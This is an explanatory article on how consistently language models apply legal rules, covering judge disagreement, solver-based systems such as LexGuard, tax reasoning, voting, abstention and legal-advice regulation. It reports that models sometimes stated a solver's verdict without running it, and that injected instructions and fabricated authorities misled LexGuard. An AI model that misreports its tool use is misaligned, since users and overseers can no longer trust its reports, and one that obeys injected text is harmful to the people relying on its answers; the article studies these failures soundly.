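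Yu and colleagues also trained models to give the same verdict on a criterion whether they judged it alone or with others. On medical conversations, training raised Qwen3 8B's agreement between the two settings from 81.9% to 87.4%. But its agreement with GPT-4.1, an older model used as the reference, fell from 77.3% to 73.1% when it judged the criteria together. The larger Qwen models and Llama 3.1 8B didn't show this drop.

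The remaining remedy changes the rules instead of the judge. Liao and colleagues had one copy of Gemma rewrite the 57 rules while another looked for scenarios on which a panel of differently instructed judges still disagreed. A penalty discouraged changes to the rules' intent. The researchers kept the two rule sets with the highest training scores from ten runs. Under these sets, 17.8% and 21.4% of 500 new scenarios went from inconsistent to consistent, and only 4.0% went the other way.

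Both rewritten sets added rules about priority, but one puts the user's explicit instructions above the safety and legal rules, and the other puts the safety and legal rules above everything else. Neither was penalised for changing the intent, and the researchers considered both to be valid readings of the original. The choice could matter a lot for the parent's question about melatonin, because the first set gives priority to a user who has asked for a straight answer, while the second requires the AI to refuse personalised medical advice. Rewriting can therefore make verdicts more consistent by settling a question that the original rules left open, and someone with authority over the rules should make that choice.

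### Disagreement over a single rule

Models can disagree about a rule even when no other rule is in the prompt. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, adapted 56 rules from the constitution Anthropic had published for its Claude models. Five models judged whether AI replies complied with the rules, one rule at a time. The judges, all since superseded, were Qwen2.5 32B, Qwen3 32B, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 3 27B.

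For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half the scenarios. The share exceeded 85% for two rules, one of which requires a reply to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit". That rule is hard to apply to a reply about a spreadsheet, for example. The measure is also strict, because a single dissent among five judges counts as disagreement. If each judge independently departed from the usual verdict 13% of the time, the panel would disagree in about half of scenarios (1 − 0.87⁵).

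He and colleagues then told the judges how to interpret the rules, using 12 strategies based on legal practice: a narrow reading that keeps to the text, a broad one that follows the purpose, and ten based on particular canons. On the five most disputed rules, disagreement was at or near its highest when the judges had no strategy. Many strategies helped with a rule about making assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with the one about humanity's benefit. The researchers had picked these rules because judges without guidance disagreed about them most, which makes it easier for any guidance to look useful.

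Agreement under a prescribed strategy also doesn't show that the strategy was right. The narrow and broad readings sometimes led to opposite verdicts on the same reply, so the choice of strategy partly determines the outcome. Without instructions, all five judges leaned towards broad readings overall, though most read a few rules narrowly.

In a separate experiment, the researchers revised the wording of five other rules. They measured disagreement among 12 versions of Qwen2.5 32B, each with a different strategy, by entropy:

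D = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

Here p(y) is the share of interpreters that give answer y. The score is 0 if everyone agrees and rises as the split becomes more even. With two possible answers and base-2 logarithms, a split of 11 to 1 scores about 0.41.

| Original rule, shortened | Revised rule, shortened | Disagreement before | Disagreement after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
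| Respect everyone's privacy and property rights | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought and expression | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The first three revisions replace a duty to act with a prohibition. A soup recipe doesn't oppose torture, so interpreters can disagree about whether it meets the original rule, but it plainly doesn't promote torture. The revised rule is clearer partly because it requires less. Most of the seven people who reviewed the chosen revisions saw no substantial change in meaning, but a legislature that replaced a duty to oppose cruelty with a ban on promoting it would have changed the law.

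### From conduct rules to statutes

The rules in these experiments govern how an AI should behave and are not statutes. "Be warm" has no elements or definitions to check, while Section 522 defines some of its terms and specifies which provisions limit others. That structure might make a model's verdicts steadier, but the extra length might make them less steady, so we can't assume that the rates Liao and colleagues report would hold for statutes.

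The direction of the error could differ too. In their test, a judge that examines each rule less closely tends to miss violations. A model that reads a bankruptcy statute this way could miss a limit on an exemption, which would mislead the debtor about which property is protected, or miss an exemption altogether, which would make the debtor lose property. OpenExempt put the laws of five states in the prompt for its advanced cases, but it also made those cases harder in other ways, so the drop in scores can't be attributed to the additional provisions alone.

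A tester could isolate it by asking the model twice whether an ordinary car is a "motor vehicle", first with only paragraph (d)(2) and the definitions in subsection (a), and then with all of section 522. Nothing in the rest of the section affects the answer, so changing it would be a mistake. If the model changed its answer about the massage table after reading the rest of the Illinois section, it might be right, provided it cited the sentence about personal use.

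## Ways to make a model apply rules more consistently

Training Gemma and rewriting the rules made its verdicts more consistent, but a company that builds legal software can't rewrite a statute and usually can't retrain a commercial model. It can instead leave the logic to a solver, let the model search the statute, or ask the model the same question several times and compare the answers.

### A drug case in LexGuard

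A solver checks formal conditions by logic and, unlike a language model, can be relied on to return the same result for the same input. Chen and colleagues built LexGuard, a system for Chinese criminal law that divides the work between the two. A model first translates each article of the criminal code into the form

article condition and clause condition ⇒ range of penalties

The article condition covers who acted, what they did and what the law protects. The clause condition covers intent, harm, causation, amounts and exceptions. Automatic checks then look for contradictions in the translated rules and test those rules on known cases.

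One agent reads each new case for the prosecution and another reads it for the defence. Each lists the facts and the articles that might apply. A further step maps those facts to the articles' formal conditions, and the solver discards any article whose conditions the facts don't meet.

Chen and colleagues describe the case of a man who sold 2 grams of methamphetamine for 1,000 yuan. The solver checked the clauses of the drug-trafficking article from the most severe down. The amount was too small for the first two, and the agents had recorded no serious circumstance for the third, so the solver selected the clause that allows up to three years in prison. Anyone can check these steps, and another seller with the same recorded facts would get the same clause.

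However, some of the recorded facts were wrong. According to the judgment as printed in the paper, the police arrested the man, who then confessed. Both agents recorded that he had turned himself in, so the solver applied a provision that allows a lighter sentence for voluntary surrender. The judgment also mentions earlier administrative detentions and compulsory drug treatment. Both agents recorded these as convictions, so the solver classified the man as a recidivist who must receive a heavier sentence. The solver's logic was sound both times. Giving the agents opposing roles didn't expose the errors, because both agents made them.

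### LexGuard compared with GPT-5.2 alone

To test LexGuard, Chen and colleagues built 8,000 pairs of short criminal cases. Each pair has a case and an edited version, with a label showing whether the edit should change which articles apply. They also tested LexGuard on cases with misleading text added and on groups of easily confused articles. They ran LexGuard on GPT-5.2, which has since been superseded, and compared it with the same model.

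| Measure | GPT-5.2 alone | LexGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Change alignment after decisive edits | 74.3% | 83.5% |
| Exactly the right articles after decisive edits | 69.1% | 77.0% |
| Same answer after misleading text was added | 5.7% | 26.0% |
| Exactly the right articles among easily confused ones | 58.6% | 88.7% |

The appendix defines the change alignment score as how well the answer matches the correct articles after the edit, so the score is closer to accuracy than to the share of answers that changed.

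LexGuard responded better to decisive facts, but it was still easy to mislead. It changed its answer in about three cases out of four when the researchers added text that should not have affected the outcome, including fabricated legal authorities and instructions to reach a particular verdict. The solver can't prevent this, because the misleading text reaches the agents that extract the facts.

The detailed results also cover few cases. The breakdown by type of edit includes at most 296 pairs, and the scores leave out the approximately 12% of pairs for which LexGuard returned no result. In the breakdown for misleading text, LexGuard named exactly the right articles in only 5% to 11% of cases even before the text was added, so its measured resistance to each kind of attack depends on two to four cases.

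The benefit seems to come from the whole design, not just the solver. On real court cases, LexGuard's F1 score for specific offences was 79.0. Without the solver it fell to 61.0, below the 69.9 that GPT-5.2 scored alone. Removing either the defence agent or the debate between similar articles also brought the score slightly below GPT-5.2's. Another table in the paper gives GPT-5.2 alone a score of 75.5 on the same dataset, so the full system's advantage may be as small as 3.5 points. An average case took ten calls to the model and 107 seconds, and cost about eight cents.

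*Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2025) described an earlier version, L4M (later renamed L4L), which ran on GPT-4o and o4-mini. After edits that changed the applicable law, L4M named 56.25% of the affected articles, almost no improvement on the 55.93% that DeepSeek V3 named without a solver. GPT-4o alone named 50.67%. All these models are now out of date. In the methamphetamine case, L4M proposed two years in prison, while the court had imposed 14 months. Both sentences fall within the three-year limit, so neither would fail the solver's check.

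### Tax law written as a program

Tax calculations give a clearer test of solvers because each has one correct answer. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tests models on the 100 tax amounts in SARA and counts an answer as correct only if it is right to the nearest dollar. The models either answered directly, translated both the statutes and the facts into Prolog, or translated only the facts and used statutes that people had already coded. If a program failed to run within ten seconds, the system gave no answer.

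| Model | Method | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Direct answer | 76 | 24 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | Model codes statutes and facts | 53 | 13 | 34 |
| GPT-5 | People coded the statutes | 86 | 9 | 5 |
| o3 | Direct answer | 56 | 44 | 0 |
| o3 | Model codes statutes and facts | 75 | 15 | 10 |
| o3 | People coded the statutes | 81 | 13 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 | Direct answer | 48 | 52 | 0 |
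| GPT-4.1 | Model codes statutes and facts | 39 | 31 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 | People coded the statutes | 87 | 8 | 5 |

When o3, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 had to code the statutes themselves, only o3 gave more correct answers than when it answered directly. When people coded the statutes, all three models did well, and GPT-4.1 did as well as GPT-5. The models also saw five similar solved cases in that setting, which probably explains part of the gain. OpenAI has since replaced all three models.

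Coding a statute once and using that program for every taxpayer removes a source of inconsistency. If a model writes a new program for each taxpayer, it may encode the same rule differently each time.

The method may also help with unfamiliar rules. In *Reasoners or Translators?*, Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) changed numbers in SARA's statutes and cases. They conclude that contamination (the presence of test material in training data) had inflated the scores of models that answer directly, and that systems with a solver handle the changes better. But they also changed the coded statutes, so the solver received each new rule already correctly translated. After a real amendment, someone would have to translate the new rule into code first.

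Translation is also where these systems most often fail, according to *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026). They had five models translate clauses from confidentiality agreements into logic, and then decide whether a clause supported a statement, contradicted it or left it open. For every model, running the solver on the translation gave less accurate answers than the model gave by itself. Claude Sonnet 4.6, since superseded, scored 83.0% by itself and 74.5% with the solver. The solver often classed a statement as left open because the translation omitted an assumption that most readers would make.

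Wang and colleagues also found that models sometimes reported a solver's verdict without running the solver. A developer should therefore check that the solver ran, since a model can write a formal-looking explanation without running it.

### The cargo bicycle in a solver

Take again the homeowner with a $4,000 cargo bicycle and no home exemption left. A simplified formal version of paragraph (d)(2) would be

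individual and has an interest and motor vehicle and no other vehicle claimed ⇒ protect up to $5,025

The solver needs a value of true or false for "motor vehicle", which the model supplies. If the value is "true", the whole bicycle is protected. If it is "false", only the $1,675 exemption for any property is available, and $2,325 stays exposed. The solver guarantees the same result for the same extracted facts, but the model still determines whether the bicycle counts as a motor vehicle. If the model outputs "false" in 70% of calls, two owners will still get opposite results 42% of the time, even though each result has a formal proof.

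A more detailed definition may only replace one unclear word with another. The Georgia court's definition requires a vehicle to be "self-propelled", and lawyers could argue about whether that covers a bicycle whose motor only assists the rider's pedalling.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that LexGuard doesn't cover case law or deliberately ambiguous provisions. One of its prompts also has the model choose "the most reasonable default" when the facts are insufficient, which hides the uncertainty before the solver runs. A better design for open questions would mark the classification as unsettled, run the solver both ways, and report that $2,325 depends on the answer. Both owners would then get the same advice and know which point to ask a lawyer about.

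### Letting the model search the statute

Another remedy is to let models search the statute with tools, which is meant to reduce errors from overlooked provisions. *DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026) compares this with putting the whole statute in the prompt, using hard problems from DeonticBench. In the search condition, models received the statute as a file and searched it through a harness, which is software that lets a model work in steps with tools. The table shows the share of tax amounts each model got right.

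| Model | Statute in the prompt | Terminus-KIRA harness | Best other harness tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 60% | 51% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 53% | 77% | 51% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 37% | 20% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 34% | 11% | 37% |

Dou and colleagues conclude that a harness helps frontier models and harms weaker open-weight ones. The largest Qwen model doesn't fit that division, since it is open-weight and scored highest of all. Qwen3.5-35B did badly with Terminus-KIRA but slightly better with Claude Code than with no harness, so the effect depended on the harness as well as the model.

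Some of the poor scores also reflect slowness, because each attempt had a ten-minute limit and a model that ran out of time was marked wrong. Across all tasks, open-weight models using Terminus-KIRA ran out of time in about 25% of attempts, compared with under 2% for the commercial models. GPT-5.2's 60% is also only 21 of the 35 tax problems.

GPT-5.2's gain may come from the harness letting it work in steps and do arithmetic in Python, rather than from searching. The researchers had turned its reasoning effort off, so it had no chance to work in steps without the harness. In the original DeonticBench tests, o3, which reasons before answering, scored 44.4% on the hard tax amounts with no harness. On yes-or-no tax questions, GPT-5.2 did worse with all three harnesses (46 to 57 out of 100) than with the statute in the prompt (60). All these models have successors, and results with reasoning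 turned off are a poor guide to how much a harness would help the newer models.

The experiment measured accuracy, not whether repeated runs agree. Searching could add variation, because two runs may search for different words and read different provisions. An agent that searches section 522 for "motor vehicle" will find paragraph (d)(2), but it may miss (d)(5), which covers any property and so does not mention vehicles. Even after finding the right paragraph, the agent must still decide whether that paragraph covers a cargo bicycle.

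### Asking several times and taking a vote

Repeated sampling is meant to reduce random variation by running the same question several times and returning the most common answer. If a model's answer on the cargo bicycle is no in 70% of calls, the majority answer will be no 78% of the time with three calls (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3) and about 97% of the time with 21. The risk that two owners get opposite answers falls from 42% with one call to 34% with three and about 5% with 21.

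Taking a majority vote over repeated calls makes the model's usual answer more common, whether or not it is right. If the usual answer to a question with one right answer is wrong, voting over 21 calls would raise the share of people misled from 70% to 97%. On an open question such as this one, the vote also hides the disagreement among the answers, which was the only sign that the point was in doubt.

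In the contract experiments by Zhang and colleagues, a vote among three calls changed accuracy by at most about one percentage point, and no change was statistically distinguishable from zero. But the same experiments show that disagreement among replies is a useful warning. For each of 93 further contracts, the researchers asked several models one question 12 times, in four formats. The last column below is calculated from their totals and counts a few invalid replies as wrong.

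| Model | Correct when all 12 answers matched | Correct when the answers varied |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92% | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 86% | 56% |

All three models have been superseded. Their answers were far less reliable on questions where they varied, so a system could reasonably send those questions to a lawyer. That would still miss many errors, because no vote or disagreement check can detect a wrong answer that the model gives every time. Between 42% and 61% of each model's wrong answers came from questions on which it gave the same wrong answer all 12 times.

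### Withholding an answer when two attempts disagree

Jurayj and colleagues tested this kind of abstention on the tax amounts. When GPT-5 had to reach the same direct answer twice, its errors fell from 24 to 9, while its correct answers fell only from 76 to 73. It gave no answer in the other 18 cases.

Comparing two different methods can catch errors that a model repeats. GPT-4.1 made 13 errors when two direct answers had to match. When a direct answer had to match the result from statutes coded by people, it made none but answered only 47 of the 100 questions.

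Abstaining also has a cost. Jurayj and colleagues estimated the cost of errors and refusals per taxpayer, counting each refusal as $270, the average American's cost of filing taxes. With statutes coded by people, a single GPT-5 run cost $15.78. Requiring two runs to agree reduced errors from nine to six but raised the cost to $29.28. (The paper's text attributes the lower figure to the two-run system, but its table lists it under the single run.) Refusals account for $13.50 and $27.00 of these totals, which leaves $2.28 for errors in both. The second run therefore didn't reduce the cost of errors on this measure, which doesn't count small underpayments.

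A second model can check the first model's answers. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) gave models a passage from a court opinion and asked which of several holdings (statements of what a court decided) the passage cited. Demir removed the correct holding from 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, making "none of these" the right answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash alone chose a wrong holding in 18.4% of all questions. Demir then accepted its answer only if it matched that of pplx-decider, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. Wrong choices fell to 9.4% of all questions, but the share of questions sent to a person even though the correct holding was listed rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

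Disagreement between models predicted legal error, at least in matching a holding to a passage, but checking for disagreement missed about half the errors. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) calls the rate at which a whole panel agrees on the same wrong answer the "shared-error floor". It was near zero in competition mathematics, where models tend to give different wrong answers, and 3% on graduate-level science questions, where models share misconceptions. In medicine, *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) reports that 100 of 746 immediately unanimous votes were wrong. Models could also agree on a wrong answer in law, for example if several default to the majority rule when the prompt states a minority rule.

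Relying on a model to abstain when it should is even riskier. When Demir removed the correct holding, Gemini 3.8 Flash still chose one of the others 38% of the time and Claude Haiku 5.5 did so 81% of the time, both at their lowest reasoning settings. Jev, another model that returns probabilities, chose a wrong holding only 30% of the time, but also abstained on 26% of the questions that did have a correct one. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that larger or more accurate models weren't necessarily better at abstaining.

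When a system abstains because its answers differed, the user can't tell whether the question is open or the model is unreliable on a settled one. The bicycle's owner needs to know that the claim is arguable, while someone asking about an ordinary car needs the correct answer, but a system that only reports disagreement would give both the same response.

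## Using these models for legal advice

The harm from a wrong answer depends on who receives it. A bankruptcy lawyer who doubts what a model says about a cargo bicycle can check section 522. A debtor usually can't, and may decide what to claim based on that one reply. A debt charity or an insurer may use a model on its website to advise thousands of people, so if the model misreads a provision, it misleads every user the provision applies to.

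### Who already asks

Clio (2026) reports that 24% of US adults have used AI to answer a legal question, another 40% would consider it, and 46% of consumers would consult AI before contacting a lawyer. Clio sells software to law firms, including AI tools, so it benefits if lawyers believe their clients have already turned to AI. *Many consumers willing to ask AI instead of a solicitor* (Rose, 2026) reports similar British research, in which four in ten adults would consider doing so. The 24% is the more useful figure because it measures use, and people who would consider using AI may not do it.

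*People with legal problems turn to chatbots for emotional support* (Hilborne, 2026) reports that some people who have a lawyer use a chatbot to check the lawyer's work. The client, who is the person least able to spot a bad answer, then has to decide whether the model or the lawyer is right.

Lawyers also use these tools, though estimates of how many do depend on the question asked. 8am (2026), another company that sells to law firms, surveyed more than 1,300 people in the legal industry in autumn 2025. It found that 46% of firms had adopted general-purpose AI tools and 34% had adopted tools made for legal work, according to LawNext's *AI adoption among legal professionals has more than doubled in a year* (2026). Yet Clio's *Small Law Firms Lag Larger Peers on Using AI to Grow Revenue* reports that 71% of solo practitioners and 75% of small firms use AI to complete legal work. Part of the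 gap is probably due to lawyers using AI tools that their firms haven't formally adopted.

Clients often don't know that their lawyers use AI. In a Clio survey of the UK and Ireland, reported by the Law Gazette, 89% of legal professionals used AI in some capacity, but only 7% of clients recalled a lawyer telling them that AI was involved in their matter. The true rate of disclosure is uncertain because some clients will have forgotten and some matters will have involved no AI.

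### Unusual cases that look ordinary

Suppose a debtor who moved to Arizona a year ago asks a chatbot whether Arizona law will protect their car in bankruptcy. Someone who has lived in Arizona for less than 730 days can't use Arizona's exemptions, but a debtor who doesn't know this has no reason to mention the move. A model that applies Arizona's statute correctly to the facts it received will still give the wrong answer.

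Brandan Davies, a criminal defence lawyer in Kansas, describes a similar problem in business law. In *Sending your lawyer AI research could increase your legal bill* (Davies, 2026), a business owner asks a chatbot whether a late shipment lets her cancel a supply contract. The chatbot finds the right paragraph of the agreement. But she doesn't think to mention that she had emailed the supplier and agreed to wait another week, which could change the advice. A lawyer would have asked what she said when she learned of the delay.

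Most experiments on rule application can't detect this failure because their prompts contain every decisive fact. In practice, someone has to work out which facts are decisive before asking the question, and lawyers do much of that by interviewing the client. A high benchmark score therefore shows how well a model handles a question that an expert has already prepared.

How a question is framed can also limit what the answer covers. Davies, who earns a living giving legal advice, notes that people facing a criminal charge naturally ask how to get it dismissed. An accurate answer to that question may include little about the prosecution's evidence, which the client needs to understand before turning down a plea offer.

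If a model gives the same verdict in 70% of runs, two people who ask it the same question will get opposite verdicts 42% of the time, and each will see only one of them. Checking the law doesn't fully protect a lawyer from this. In the study of 500 split decisions, the expert who read opposing answers found no unsound analysis in any of them, so a lawyer who verified every citation in one answer would have had no reason to suspect that the next run would favour the other side. Asking the model for the best opposing argument, or asking again in a new session, is a better way to catch this problem than reading the first answer more carefully.

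Language models can do badly when they answer housing law questions directly, and many people with housing problems have no lawyer. On the hard housing problems that Dou and colleagues selected, the eight main models, all since superseded, scored between 33 and 46 out of 100 when they wrote a program without worked examples. When they answered directly, as a chatbot would answer a tenant, they scored between 17 and 32. Scores that far below chance suggest that the models tended towards the same wrong answers, or that the answer key has faults. Because the researchers had kept problems that models failed, the scores are weak evidence of how models would do on an average tenant's question. Across the whole benchmark, a large share of the failures were wrong answers, and models gave more wrong answers and abstained less often when they answered directly than when they wrote a program.

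Bad advice that leads someone to drop a claim leaves little evidence. For example, a bankruptcy trustee never sees an exemption that a misadvised debtor failed to claim. Rose's *LeO* (2026) describes research by the Legal Ombudsman, which handles complaints about lawyers in England and Wales. The research found that AI acts as an informal filter before people complain, and is more likely to discourage complaints than encourage them. That may save time if the complaints are weak, but if some are strong, the Ombudsman never sees them.

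### Law professors who preferred the model

The best evidence in favour of these tools comes from contract law. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) recruited 16 professors from 14 US law schools who teach from the same casebook. The professors wrote questions like those students ask in office hours, and the researchers chose 40. Ten were about a case or a code provision, ten about a legal doctrine, ten about policy, and ten were hypotheticals about how the law applies to new facts.

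Each professor answered ten questions written by others. Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google tool that could consult the casebook, answered all 40 questions and were instructed to keep to the length of the professors' own model answers. The professors then compared 2,918 pairs of answers without knowing who or what had written them, and chose the answer in each pair that they would rather give to a student.

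Professors preferred the model's answer to a colleague's about three times in four. They flagged 3.5% of the models' answers and 12.1% of the professors' answers as harmful to a student's learning. Nearly 40% of one professor's answers were flagged, but leaving that person out would only lower the professors' average to about 10%. The models did almost as well on hypotheticals, where Gemini won 74% of comparisons, as on questions about cases and code provisions, where it won 77%. Style explained part of the preference, since longer answers tended to win, but the models won more often than their style alone would predict.

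The professors labelled eight of the ten hypotheticals as having a clear answer, though some had unusual facts. In one, a seller will accept a buyer's agreement only in 100-foot sky-written letters reading "Contracts Are Cool", and the buyer sends a telegram instead. In another, someone promises $10,000 to the winner of a swimming race to Alcatraz and revokes the offer through a bullhorn when the swimmers are halfway. Disputes like these have probably rarely been litigated, but the rules that decide them are taught in every first-year contracts course.

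The study is therefore good evidence that models can apply a familiar rule to unusual facts, but it doesn't test most of what makes a real client's case risky. Both the professors and the researchers avoided niche topics, no question depended on a recent change in the law, and every hypothetical came with its important facts already chosen. Only two of the 40 questions were labeled as having a false premise, as a confused client's question might. The professors also judged answers in pairs, which can't show whether another student asking the same question would have received the same advice.

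The professors' answers were weaker than paid legal advice would be, because the researchers asked them to spend no more than three minutes on each answer and to avoid research. A practising lawyer who handled a client's unusual problem that way would be careless. Still, many people's realistic alternative to a chatbot is a quick reply from a lawyer they happen to know, and the conditions are about right for that comparison.

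The professors judged models from 2025. Salinas and colleagues later used the model Llama-4 Maverick as the judge and found that newer systems also beat the professors, with Claude Opus 4.7 first and ChatGPT 5.4 second. Both have since been replaced. In the professors' own comparisons, access to the casebook didn't help. NotebookLM beat the plain Gemini model only 42% of the time, even on questions whose answers were in the book. The researchers suggest that the model had already learned basic contract law and that a long text may have interfered with its answers. An organisation that adds its own documents to a model should test whether they improve on the model alone.

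### Whether to break a contract

A seller has agreed to deliver goods, and then a second buyer offers more. The seller could break the first contract, pay damages that leave the first buyer no worse off, and still make a profit. Rizner and Matthew Krzus gave five models versions of this problem and collected 158,388 decisions, which Rizner reports in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*. Rizner works for Filevine, which sells legal software.

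| Model | Advised breaking the contract | Change when told to act as the client's attorney |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | none |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | down 21.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3.9% | up 24.4 points |

Newer models have superseded all three. Every model tested correctly worked out that breaking the contract became profitable at about $2,001, so arithmetic can't explain the spread. Rizner suggests that the models may reflect different views of what a contract is. Some lawyers treat it as a promise to be kept, and others as a choice between performing and paying damages.

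The result is weaker evidence of inconsistent rule application than the range of recommendations suggests. The models could agree entirely about the law, which generally makes a seller who breaks a contract pay damages, and still differ about whether a client should break the contract and pay. A careful lawyer would explain the option and leave the choice to the client, who may care about reputation or about keeping a promise. But someone who asks one model gets a recommendation and has no way to know that another popular model would almost always recommend the opposite.

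Asking the same model again wouldn't reveal this, because GPT-5 gave the same advice every time and Claude Opus 4.1 did almost every time. The contract's wording also affected the advice. When the contract fixed in advance what the seller would owe for breaking it, the models recommended breaking it 8.9 points more often on average. People in an earlier psychological experiment reacted to such clauses in the same direction.

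Rizner recommends that lawyers disclose which models and prompts they use and check important advice against several systems. Such a check would have exposed the disagreement here, but it is less useful against errors that models share. Rizner also suggests that parties who expect to rely on AI name a "model of record" in their contract. This would settle which answer counts, but it would not make that answer any better, and the model may be withdrawn long before the contract ends.

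### What lawyers must check

Specialised research tools were supposed to make checking easier by grounding answers in real legal sources. *Hallucination-Free?*, a study by Magesh and colleagues in the Journal of Empirical Legal Studies, found that three of them gave incorrect or misleading answers to between 17% and 33% of its questions. Davies still cites those figures in December 2026, but they come from tests in 2024 and are out of date, since vendors have replaced the underlying models several times. The kind of error it found is still worth knowing about, because a reader can find the cited case on a court's website, feel reassured, and never notice that the judge didn't say what the tool claims.

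The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024) applies lawyers' existing duties to generative AI. Lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what the tool can and can't do, and how much they must verify depends on the tool and the task. They must also protect confidential information and supervise staff who use the tool, and they may not bill clients for hours it saved. Sometimes they must tell the client they are using it, for example when its output will influence an important decision. The opinion is advisory, and each state sets its own binding rules.

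Verification of this kind works better against invented cases and misquoted statutes than against misapplied rules. A lawyer who confirms that the cited rule exists may not notice that the model has applied the better-known rule of other states, or that a fact missing from the prompt would reverse the result. A lawyer who knows the field will often notice these problems, but one who uses the model because the matter is outside their field is closer to the position of the debtor.

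### Who may give advice at all

US states forbid practising law without a licence. Traditionally, anyone may give general legal information, but only lawyers may give advice about a particular person's situation. A website that prints paragraph (d)(2) gives information, while a chatbot that tells a debtor the paragraph covers their car applies a rule to facts, which is what lawyers are licensed to do. How far these laws apply to software is much less settled than how they apply to people.

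New York's Senate Bill S7263 would create a right to sue over certain chatbot responses. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S7263A* (2025) would add a section to the General Business Law on liability for chatbot responses. As the law firm Dechert described the bill before its latest amendment, it would bar a chatbot from giving "any substantive response, information, or advice" that licensing laws already stop unlicensed people from giving in law, medicine, engineering and other professions.

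The chatbot's "proprietor" would be responsible. Holland & Knight's *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice* explains that the term covers whoever owns, operates or deploys the chatbot, but not a developer that only licenses the technology to someone else. A debt charity could therefore be liable for advice from a model it did not help train. Users could sue for their actual losses and, according to CLEAR's *New York bill on AI and unauthorized practice of a profession*, might also recover attorneys' fees if the violation was wilful. Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors* says proprietors would also have to tell users that they are talking to a chatbot, in type at least as large as any other text on the site.

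The sponsors of the New York bill want only licensed humans to give professional advice. *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) accepts that a chatbot posing as a lawyer is dangerous, but objects that the bill covers far more than impersonation and leaves courts to guess how to distinguish giving information from practicing law. That objection has force for a tool that applies rules, since almost any useful answer about someone's own car would count as "substantive".

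The bill is not law. According to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025), the Senate amended it on May 26, 2026 and sent it to the Rules Committee on June 5, where it was still waiting in November. The same thing had happened in June 2025. The Assembly's version had reached third reading, the stage before a vote, on June 1. Both versions lapse at the end of the year unless the legislature passes them. The May amendment rewrote the definitions and introduced the term "covered profession", which refers to a list of licensing statutes, so earlier commentary may describe outdated wording.

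A right to sue also helps only people who discover that bad advice harmed them, and a debtor who never makes a valid claim probably won't. Liability is more likely when the harm is obvious, such as a missed court deadline. To find less obvious errors, an organisation has to look for them before it releases the system to the public.

### A test plan for an organisation

Testing a model on a random sample of real questions can miss the problem because the sample may include few unusual cases. Suppose a debt charity's chatbot answers 10,000 questions a year, of which 300 come from people who have recently moved between states. The model is right on 97% of the ordinary questions and 60% of those from people who have moved. It gives 411 wrong answers, so its overall accuracy is about 96%. A random sample of 200 questions would include only about six from people who had moved, with two or three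 wrong answers among them. A tester who wrote 100 such questions would see about 40 wrong answers.

The evidence on how models fail suggests which cases to write:

| Test | What the tester does | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats | Asks each question 20 times, then again in other words | The verdict changes on a determinate question |
| Paired cases | Changes one irrelevant detail, then one decisive fact | The model gets any version in the group wrong |
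| Missing fact | Deletes the decisive fact | The model answers without asking for it |
| Rare local rule | Picks facts on which the local rule and the majority rule conflict | The model gives the majority rule's result |
| Changed law | Dates the same facts before and after an amendment | The model applies the wrong version |
| Referral | Mixes open questions with settled ones | The model settles an open question, or refers a settled one |

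The tester should run the whole system as the public will use it, with its instructions, search tools and documents. A system that includes a solver needs the same tests, because the model still selects the facts the solver receives. Twenty repeats will catch severe instability but can easily miss a rare answer.

Models seem to do worst on rules that only a minority of states follow, so an organisation that serves one state should start by testing the points on which that state's law differs from most others. Someone who knows the local law has to write those test cases.

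The organisation can use the vehicle exemption to test whether a model applies changes in the law, with two cases that differ only in the filing date. In both, a debtor has a car worth $4,800, with no loan on it and no other exemption left. If the bankruptcy case began on April 1, 2025, the law protects the whole car. If it began a day earlier, the limit was $4,450 and $350 of the car's value is unprotected. A model that uses the figure printed in the Code will answer $2,400 both times. The organisation should update the test when the amounts change again, which is due in April 2028. It also has to repeat its tests when the provider updates the model, which may happen without a change of name.

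Even if the model passes all 100 cases of some unusual type, its true failure rate could still be about 3%, since a model with that rate would pass all 100 about one time in 20. That rate may be acceptable for questions about which form to use but not for questions about whether to appeal against an eviction, where a wrong answer could do more harm.

Salinas and colleagues advise anyone who deploys a model as a tutor to limit its scope, let it refuse when uncertain, and give students an easy way to take unusual questions to a teacher. The same advice suits a legal service, but recognising unusual questions is difficult. Dou and colleagues suggest handing uncertain cases to a stronger model, but leave developing reliable confidence signals to future work. Disagreement between runs or between models is a usable signal, but it misses many errors, as the tests of abstention showed.

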